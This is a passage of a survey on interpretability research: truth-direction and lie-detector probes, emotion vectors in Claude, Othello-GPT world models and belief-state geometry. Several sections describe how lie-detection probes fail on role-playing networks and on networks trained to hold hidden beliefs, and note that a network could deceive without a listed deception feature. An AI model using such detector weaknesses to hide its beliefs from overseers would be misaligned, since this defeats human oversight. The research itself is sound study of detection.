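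In the network that adds apples and oranges, describing the units by their total and difference mixes the blocks and turns an intervention on one variable into a rule involving both. Setting the apples to 0 means setting unit 1 to 0, whatever unit 2 is. In terms of the total and the difference, the same change turns (5, 1) into (2, −2) if there are 3 apples and 2 oranges, but turns (7, −1) into (4, −4) if there are 3 apples and 4 oranges. Setting the total or the difference to a fixed value can't reproduce this change, because both new values depend on the number of oranges. The theorem takes the division into blocks as given, however, and doesn't determine whether apples and oranges were the right blocks.

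Some of the disagreement between sparse autoencoders may be harmless in this way. If two runs cover the same plane with different pairs of directions, a researcher can treat the plane as one block and lose nothing. Paulo and Belrose compared features one at a time, so their figures don't measure how often this happens. Choosing between separate features for "blue" and "square" and a single feature for "blue square" is partly a choice of detail, since "blue" is present whenever any of the three blue combinations is. But the two descriptions could differ on a shape that never appeared in blue during the autoencoder's training. A separate "blue" feature would still register its colour, while the list of combinations would have no entry for it.

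*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* provides the clearest rivals, which are among six transformers built by hand. Each decides whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the sequence from 1 to 10. The other two look for repeated numbers, which is enough because the networks' vocabulary contains no numbers outside that range. The average score was 0.01 between the two groups and 0.43 among the four that sort.

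Sorting and looking for repeats give the same answer for every list of ten numbers from 1 to 10. But if someone adds 11 to the vocabulary and enters the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 11, a network that sorts will reject the list, while one that only looks for repeats will accept it.

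## Identifying concepts

The networks that sort behave differently from those that look for repeats only when given an unfamiliar number. Similarly, a direction in activation space may behave like the concept of a bank on ordinary text, while unusual text may show that it represents something narrower. To test for a concept, researchers first have to say what its causal role includes.

### What a concept has to do

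Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that many theories of representation rely on the first two of Harding's criteria, information and use. The information criterion works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use criterion leaves many cases undecided, so theories increasingly combine the two.

For the concept of a financial bank, these criteria suggest four requirements. The state should occur when a text is about banks, whether the text says "lender", "the place that turned down her mortgage", or *banque* in French. It should lead to the right inferences, for instance that a bank has depositors and can fail. It should combine with other concepts, so that "the bank has closed" and "the bank hasn't closed" have different consequences. And it should be possible for the state to occur by mistake, as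 when a text describes a pawnshop and the network treats it as a bank.

A detector responds to the right things, but no later computation depends on it. A lever changes the output when someone strengthens it, but doesn't respond to the right things in normal use. In the three-unit network that copies a number to its output, the first unit is a detector and the second is a lever. Only the third unit both responds to the number and determines the output, but it is still far short of a concept because the network draws no inferences from the number and doesn't combine it with anything.

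### Truth directions

Truth is a demanding test case because true statements share no common subject or vocabulary. It is also a useful one because if a network internally marked statements as true or false, people could check whether it was lying.

Early probes for truth failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a published set of probes on a Llama network with 33 billion weights. The probes were trained on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, and correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about general science, a topic not in their training data. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy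 on the negated statements only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in sentences without "not".

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simpler statements and included their opposites. The statements were about where cities are, which of two numbers is larger, or what a Spanish word means. To find a truth direction in Llama-2, they subtracted the average activation vector of the false statements from that of the true ones. In the two larger networks, probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger" and "smaller", correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

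They then tested whether the directions affect the output. The network read two translations labelled true or false, then a new one to judge. They added the direction to its activations on false statements or subtracted it on true ones. A score of 0 means this had no effect, and a score of 1 means the network called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or called true statements false as confidently as it did false ones.

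| Source of the direction (Llama-2, 13 billion weights) | False treated as true | True treated as false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The last direction separates text that ends in the network's most likely next word from text that ends in its hundredth most likely, a distinction that has nothing to do with truth. As a classifier of true statements, it did worse than chance on some of the datasets. Yet it changed the network's verdicts more than the direction derived from number comparisons, which classified translations almost perfectly. A large effect on the output therefore doesn't show which concept a direction represents.

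This may be partly because likelihood and truth are strongly correlated on these translations (0.95 in the largest network). The correlation is −0.89 for negated translations, so repeating the intervention on those would better distinguish the two.

### Finding truth by its logic

People have to supply the labels for an ordinary truth probe, so it may learn what people consider true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposes a method that needs no labels, on the grounds that truth obeys logical relations that few other properties obey. For each question, the probe reads the activations for the answer "yes" and for the answer "no", and gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

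[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Accuracy was often above 80%, but it was 62% on GPT-J, the one network in the study with the same basic design as ChatGPT.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no property of the questions meets this condition perfectly. Suppose a probe detects whether a question has an even number of letters. If it does, the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, so the first term is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the second is min(1, 0)² = 0. If it doesn't, the probe gives p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, and the total is again 0.

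A linear probe can't express every property, so what it learns depends on which property is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews' tone fell to 50%, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. When the prompts instead included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes learned Alice's opinion.

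Levinstein and Herrmann saw the same failure with plain statements and their negations. Their probes met the logical condition almost exactly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In the last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it.

Adding more logical constraints would rule out some rivals. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might find "true and commonly believed" instead of "true", but an obscure truth and its negation both lack that property, so a test requiring exactly one of them to have it would rule it out. Truth in some other possible world is much harder to exclude. In a world exactly like this one except that Paris is in Spain, every statement is still either true or false, and a conjunction is still true when both its parts are. The other rules of logic hold there too, so no logical test can distinguish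 truth in that world from truth in this one.

### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, concluded that a belief-like state has to meet several standards together, each to some degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the network should know.
- Coherence: it fits together logically and doesn't change when someone rephrases a statement.
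- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the network relies on it in producing its output.

Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a network tracks truth, because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where the true claims are also the widely accepted ones. The two philosophers treat uniformity across subjects as partly a matter of convenience. If a network recorded truth about cities in one place and about numbers in another, it might still track truth, but the network would be hard for people to read.

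An analogy from their earlier paper explains why use matters. Someone predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, because he buys shares based on his own forecasts. To test for use, a researcher could push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then see whether the network recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. This is a more demanding test than asking the network for the word "true" or "false", because the network has to combine the altered belief with other information.

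Recent studies have found truth directions that meet some of these standards under some conditions. *Truth is Universal* used two directions to handle negation, one for truth and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not", and reported 94% accuracy on simple statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this arrangement only in the earlier layers of Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 on, but between layers 4 and 10 it got almost all negated statements backwards. By the middle layers, one direction worked for both negated and non-negated statements.

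Poulis and colleagues found less uniformity on harder tasks. One task was to judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on that task ranked a true statement above a false one 82% of the time, but a probe trained on lists of two cities did so only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

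Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation of why language models have directions that separate true statements from false ones. They trained a small transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true from false because this helped it predict what came next. A direction with this origin might track whatever the current text treats as true.

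Role-play is one way to test lie-detection probes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three networks playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to identify the falsehoods, especially when the same character gave both right and wrong answers. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 networks to hold hidden beliefs and used the networks' written reasoning to confirm that they held them. Probes that had done well on networks told to lie did much worse on these networks, and Cooney concluded that no current detector supports confident claims about what a network believes.

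*Social Priors* (2026) gives more favourable evidence. A truth direction found once in Qwen3-32B, an open network from Alibaba, ranked true statements above false ones at least 94% of the time in each of 15 networks. Some of these networks had been trained further on one of four rival accounts of the world. Negating a claim moved it towards falsehood if it came from the account the network had accepted, and towards truth if it came from one of the other three. A state that follows what a network has accepted can be wrong, as a belief can. But when the threshold was set so that only 1% of false statements were classified as true, the direction typically identified just half of the true ones.

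### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was in public use. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word about a character feeling that emotion. They then averaged the model's activations on the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the directions along which activations vary most in neutral text.

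The resulting vectors respond to varied forms of the concept. They were active in documents unlike the stories and in messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone whose dog died that morning. In another test, users' messages stayed almost the same except for the amount of a painkiller they said they had taken. The vectors' activity changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous. Detecting emotional words couldn't explain this change.

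To test the vectors' effects, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rate highly (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to rate poorly (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was previously chosen half the time over another would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added.

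They repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector's normal activity correlated with high ratings, the more adding the vector raised them (r = 0.85). A vector that merely changed the ratings when added would show no such correlation, because its effect would be unrelated to when it is normally active. Still, the result may depend mainly on how pleasant or unpleasant each emotion is. If "blissful" and "proud" both raise ratings because both are pleasant, the experiment shows that pleasantness has a causal role in Claude's choices, but not that bliss and pride have different roles. Showing that would require a choice in which the two emotions lead people to act differently.

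The vectors track the emotion that matters at the current point in the text, but not who feels it. The same "afraid" vector can be active whether the user, a character or Claude is frightened, though Claude can work out whose emotion it was from earlier words. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the vector's presence doesn't show that Claude feels anything.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Success with single directions has encouraged a much more ambitious view, the *strong feature hypothesis*, which combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the claim that each direction stands for one concept that people can understand. If both are true, a complete list of features would describe everything the network does, and someone could make the network safe by checking the list for dangerous entries. Few researchers defend the hypothesis in this form, but plans to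 catalogue a network's features depend on something like it. Anthropic built a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features, and its researchers thought orders of magnitude more might remain to be found.

Critics within the field doubt that the world divides into simple concepts that could be listed. Even "dog" covers many breeds, and a larger list can always split it further. Taken to the extreme, the list would have one entry for every example in the data and would explain nothing. Sparse autoencoders are unstable, as one would expect if no particular division were correct.

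Some states may also have a clear function without standing for anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter's value makes sense only to someone who knows the program. Labelling such a state by the texts that activate it most strongly would give a misleading label or none. Even a good label may leave unclear what a feature responds to. The "Arabic feature" a network uses to recognise Arabic, for example, might respond to the alphabet or to the grammar.

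The most serious objection is that a network can act on information that it doesn't represent in any one place. Dennett argued this in an essay on styles of mental representation. A chess player may always move knights correctly without an inner statement of the rule, because many separate habits produce the right moves. If every ability required an inner representation, the ability to read that representation would require another, and so on without end. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, may choose a move because it did better than the alternatives in a search through thousands of continuations. The choice appears somewhere in its activations, but the reasons may exist only in the search as a whole.

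A concept's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it, and a network with no listed feature for deception could still deceive. This doesn't count against the many directions that researchers have found and tested.

### Circles and onions

Some transformers represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with neighbouring days about 51° apart. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday are identical along the first direction, and no other single direction recovers the order of the week either. In the plane, "two days later" is always the same turn of 103°, including from Saturday to Monday. Experimenters have changed networks' answers to questions such as "What is two days after Monday?" by altering only the position on the circle, so the plane has a causal role as a unit. A list with a separate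 feature for each day would omit the relation between days that the network uses.

Some small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, use concentric codes known as "onions". When such a network has to memorise and repeat a sequence, it can use the same directions for every position and distinguish the positions by the size of the activations.

Suppose that symbol A is (1, 0), symbol B is (0, 1), and each position counts for a tenth as much as the one before. The sequence A, B, A becomes

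(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The network can read the symbols back one at a time. The first number is larger, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1). The second number is now larger, so the second symbol is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the last symbol is A.

No linear probe can read the second symbol, because the eight possible sequences all lie on one straight line and a linear probe can divide that line at only one point. In order along the line, the sequences begin AA, AA, AB, AB, BA, BA, BB, BB, so the second symbol changes three times. Yet the whole code is a sum of directions, and adding (0.1, −0.1) always changes a second symbol from B to A. A researcher who relied on linear probes would conclude that the network had not stored the second symbol, although it can repeat the sequence perfectly. Larger networks of this type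 have room to give each position its own subspace, and tend to do so.

### From concepts to propositions

Even a complete and correct list of active concepts would leave out much of what people want to know. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The list also would not show the network's attitude to a proposition, for example whether it believes that a war has broken out or wants one to break out. Chalmers therefore argues for *propositional interpretability*, which aims to identify attitudes such as belief, desire and supposition towards whole propositions. The long-term goal is a "thought log" with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess" and "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win".

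The first difficulty is identifying which concepts go together. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Peru. Probes for names and countries would detect all four concepts, but they would detect the same four if Greg lived in Peru and Anna in Italy. Work by Feng and colleagues, which Chalmers discusses, suggests that networks mark the pairs in a separate *binding subspace*, where Greg's vector and Italy's share one value and Anna's and Peru's share another. A further probe compares these values and is used to recover the proposition LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The method is promising, but it detects only the kinds of proposition that researchers have prepared probes for, and a thought log would also need to include kinds that nobody expected.

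After researchers edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which follows from the edited fact. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed what the network wrote about the tower but not what it wrote about Rome, so it is hard to say that the network had come to believe a proposition relating the two.

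The second difficulty is identifying the network's attitude toward a proposition. The network might accept LivesIn(Greg, Italy), suppose it for the sake of argument, or include it in a story it is writing. A reliable truth direction could help distinguish these cases, but the results on role-play show that current ones often can't. Chalmers also notes that many beliefs are inactive most of the time. In a network these would be stored in the weights, so a log of activations would not include them until something activated them.

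Chalmers avoids the question of whether networks have minds by using a looser sense of "attitude" that applies even to a thermostat. A thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees while aiming for 70. Both states are about the temperature, but the second is a goal because of its role in switching on the heating.

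## Identifying world-models

Chalmers's thought log would list propositions one at a time, whereas a world-model also has to match the relations within a domain. Someone who says that a network has a world-model may be making any of three claims:

- **Decoding:** a probe can read facts about the domain from the network's activations.
- **Structure:** the states that the probe reads are related to one another as the things they stand for are.
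- **Use:** the network relies on those states and relations to produce its outputs.

Suppose a network gives directions on a metro. If a probe can identify the passenger's current station from the activations, that is evidence only of decoding. It might be evidence of structure if the same change to the activations turned the state for any station into the state for the next stop. To show use, researchers could replace one station's state with another's and check whether the network then gives directions from the new station. By these standards, the map of the world that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded from Llama-2 is good evidence of decoding, weak evidence of structure and no evidence of use.

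### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose the board game Othello because it is small enough to test properly. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of each disc.

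Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512 dimensions, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network learned to predict the next one without receiving the rules or any picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this result, because another copy, trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

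The next step was to train probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, while probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%. A probe with a hidden layer can do some of the computation itself, but the same kind of probe misclassified more than 25% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so the trained network must have learned most of the necessary computation.

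To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, repeated this in each later layer, and let the network finish. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's top ten predictions and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Such boards never appeared in training, so the network can't have memorised their legal moves. Edits of this kind may push activations outside their natural range, but that alone seems unlikely to produce almost exactly the right list of moves.

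### Black or white, mine or theirs

Because their linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that those probes had been trained on the wrong categories. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

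| What the probe predicts for each square | Kind of probe | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 20.4% |
| Black, white or empty | With a hidden layer | 1.7% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | Linear | 0.4% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "theirs", and let t be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can only add multiples of m and t, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the equivalent of their product. The scores fit this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a linear probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. Nanda and colleagues measured 75% for linear probes of black and white.

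Switching categories also made editing much simpler. Adding a single vector for "mine" or "theirs" in each layer left 0.10 errors per board, about as few as the earlier method left. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc and left 0.02 errors per board.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "mine" and "theirs" and "black" and "white", but, as in the apples and oranges example, the two vocabularies differ in which interventions are simple. Adding one fixed vector makes a disc "mine" at any point in the game, whereas making it black requires adding that vector on Black's turns and the opposite one on White's. The rules of Othello also treat both players alike, so with "mine" and "theirs" the network needs only one set of rules for legal moves, instead of the two it would need with "black" and "white".

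Nanda and colleagues also had independent evidence for their choice. Some of the network's attention heads took in information only from the current player's moves, and others only from the opponent's. Without such evidence, a researcher whose linear probe failed could keep inventing categories until one worked. A probe may fail because the researcher chose variables the network doesn't use, a danger that Nanda and colleagues call "projecting our preconceptions". They add that the right variable isn't always obvious even afterwards. If a network that calculates gravity contained a unit whose activation equalled the square of a distance, one could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

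The finding extends to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including Llama-2 and Mistral, and finds further evidence that they learn the layout of the board.

### One board, many local rules

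Othello-GPT can't work out the board as a person would, by replaying the game and updating the discs after each move, because a game lasts up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It also can't start from the finished board of the previous move, because that board is complete only in the later layers, and the early layers of the next move can't use their output.

The forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that the network uses many local rules instead. For example, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one unit in an early layer shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule applies only to those squares, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. Other units detect lines of discs that make a particular move legal. Units in three of the later layers detect about three quarters of the 1,036 such lines almost perfectly.

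Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each unit, they looked for a decision tree, a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, that predicted the unit's activation. In the sixth layer, counting from 0, trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 units. They then switched off the units for one line of discs. For moves outside the centre, this reduced the network's probability for the move to almost zero in 7.7% of the cases where that line made the move legal, but in only 0.8% of the cases where a different line did. The effect is specific but small, and the researchers infer that the network also has other mechanisms.

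The local rules describe how the network computes the board, while the edits show what the board state does once the network has computed it. The rules therefore don't undercut the evidence from the edits, although some critics would say that a collection of local rules isn't a world-model. The rules count more heavily against a strong claim about structure. A person understands that a line of trapped discs works the same way everywhere on the board, and could apply this to a ten-by-ten board. A network with a separate rule for each line has no basis for doing so.

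A reader of the post raises a good objection to drawing too sharp a contrast. A short program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks when it runs, and if a machine performed them all at once, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated rules. If a short description generates the whole list of rules, the network may be running one algorithm in parallel. This applies Dennett's compression test to the rules. The rule for A4 has no exact copies elsewhere on the board, which suggests that the list wouldn't compress perfectly.

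The network can sometimes predict legal moves without first computing the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one in which it had the whole board right. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions as intended in these positions, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The board state therefore affects the predictions throughout the game, but the network also has other ways to find legal moves.

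### Belief states

The moves of an Othello game determine the board completely, but in most domains the evidence leaves several possibilities open, and a good predictor must track how likely each one is. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen et al., 2024) studies this with a hidden Markov process, which moves randomly among unobservable states and emits a symbol at each step. A *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer who knows how the process works would assign to the hidden states after reading the symbols so far.

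If η is the current belief state and x is the next symbol, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·1)

T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of emitting x and moving from the first state to the second. Dividing by the sum of the entries makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Their main process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C, and each state favours one symbol. An observer starts with a probability of one third for each state. After seeing A, the observer's belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After A and then B, it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), while B and then A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle. Each symbol maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next symbol does the same to that copy, so the belief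 states for all possible sequences form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next symbol would contain this fractal, and that a linear map could find it. They trained a network with four layers and 64 dimensions, then fitted a linear regression from its final activations to the belief states. The regression reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so points were typically off by about 0.02. The fit was about as good when they trained the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so fitting to the belief states wasn't enough by itself to produce the fractal.

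Mess3 is an easy case in one respect, because each belief state corresponds to a different set of probabilities for the next symbol, which the network has to calculate anyway. Shai and colleagues also tested a harder process, which emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol but differ about later ones. Distances between the states decoded from the network closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that was useful only for predicting later symbols. However, no single layer contained the whole pattern, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all the layers, which also makes it easier for a regression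 to find a fit.

These results are about decoding and structure. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs using anything like the formula, or what happens when someone changes those beliefs.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer produces the belief states. The formula processes the symbols in order, but attention processes them all at once. They proposed that attention starts from the long-run average and adds a separate correction for each past symbol, with smaller corrections for older ones. In the version of Mess3 above, this gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14) after A and then B. The last number is negative, so it can't be a probability, and the rest of the layer has to turn this sum into the true belief state. Their proposal therefore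 predicts a different fractal halfway through the layer. They found this fractal in trained networks, along with attention weights that shrank with distance at the predicted rate. This is better evidence about the mechanism than another good fit at the end of the layer, because it confirms a prediction about an intermediate step.

Real domains also have many parts that change at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent hidden processes together and gave each combination of their outputs its own symbol, so the 432 symbols did not show that there were five parts. Joint beliefs about all combinations of hidden states would need 3⁵ − 1, or 242, dimensions, while separate beliefs about each process would need only 5 × 2, or 10. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations,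 and larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. Even when added noise made separate beliefs less accurate than joint ones, networks learned the separate beliefs first and moved away from them only later.

All of these networks learned artificial languages. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary writing. A Gemma 2 network wrote the text while Jerpelea added one of eight unrelated directions to its activations. Each direction stood for a position on a ring, and the choice occasionally moved one step around it. A linear probe on a new network trained on this text recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden position with an R² of 0.49. But it scored 0.41 on a control network whose training text used the same eight directions without the ring, so most of the success came from recognising the directions.

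The evidence of structure was clearer. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight states, using only text from before the first switch so that traces of the previous state couldn't create a ring by themselves. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, the true one fitted the averages best. For the control networks, the true arrangement ranked somewhere in the middle.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) studies a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, a network in which nobody had planted a variable. Levinson searched for groups of features whose combined activity formed a triangle or a pyramid, and found 13. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also scored higher than random groups when Levinson changed the position and checked the text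 that followed. That group seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is much weaker than the evidence from small networks.

### Accurate predictions without the right map

A network can predict well and still lack the structure a person would use for the same task. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The networks almost always proposed possible turns, and a probe could usually read the current junction from their activations.

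Their tests come from the theory of finite automata. Suppose two routes lead to the same junction and the passengers have the same destination. A network that keeps track of the junction should accept the same continuations after both routes. If the routes lead to different junctions, it should accept some continuations after one and not the other. The networks often failed both tests. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets that don't exist, some running over others at impossible angles. Forcing the network off its chosen route at about 1% of turns reduced its success from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

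Predicting legal moves is a poor test of a world-model because it can be easy to do without one. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that ignored the board would therefore rarely make an illegal move early in the game.

These results are consistent with the ones on Othello. Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Othello-GPT, and the network trained on random games did well while the one trained on championship games did not. Li and colleagues had found the same contrast, with their best probe wrong on 9.4% of squares for the championship network. Random games cover far more of the possible boards. Similarly, networks trained on random taxi routes handled detours better than those trained on the shortest routes. Whether a network learns a map evidently depends on whether a map helps predict its training data.

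In 2025, Vafa and others tested a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. They trained it further on a few examples to output the force on each planet instead. Its answers didn't follow Newton's law, under which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. They searched for a formula that fit its answers and got a different, meaningless one for each sample of solar systems. In a similar test, networks trained on Othello tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

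Learning a new task from a few examples shows which distinctions a network picks up most easily, but it may have used different ones in its original task. A network could also model orbits well without modeling forces. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that accurate orbit prediction requires Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network has no model of the solar system.

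### Theorems about capable agents

Some theorems seem to guarantee that any sufficiently capable system has a world-model. The oldest is in Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator, such as a thermostat, measures a system's state and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. If a good regulator takes different actions at different times in the same state, those actions must all lead to the same outcome, so always taking one of them would keep the outcome just as predictable. The simplest good regulator's action is therefore a function of the system's state.

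Conant and Ashby called such a function a model, which is a very weak sense of the word. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above it qualifies, although it detects only whether the room is warmer or colder than that. If one action were best in every state, a regulator that always took it would qualify without detecting anything. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can observe the system completely, so it needs no memory or inference.

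John Wentworth proposed a stronger version in 2021. The regulator observes some evidence, stores a summary of it, and only then learns which of many tasks it must perform. If any two different probability distributions over the system's state would call for different actions in at least one task, the summary has to distinguish them. The smallest adequate summary is then equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's state given the evidence, which Shai and colleagues call a belief state.

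*General Agents Contain World Models* (Jonathan Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone can work out an environment's probabilities from an agent's choices alone, provided the agent's chance of success is close to the best possible for every goal up to a certain length. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, fixed probabilities and no dead ends, and that the agent can observe all of it.

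Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways: by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most 60 times in 100 pulls, or by pressing a blue button and then having it open more than 60 times. A capable agent presses blue. If the experimenter changes 60 to 80, it presses red. The experimenter can infer the probability from the number at which the agent switches. An agent that achieves only 80% of the best possible chance of success must still press blue at 68 and red at 71, so the estimate is quite precise. Goals that involve more pulls give better estimates. Richens and colleagues show that such precision is not guaranteed for agents that pursue only immediate results.

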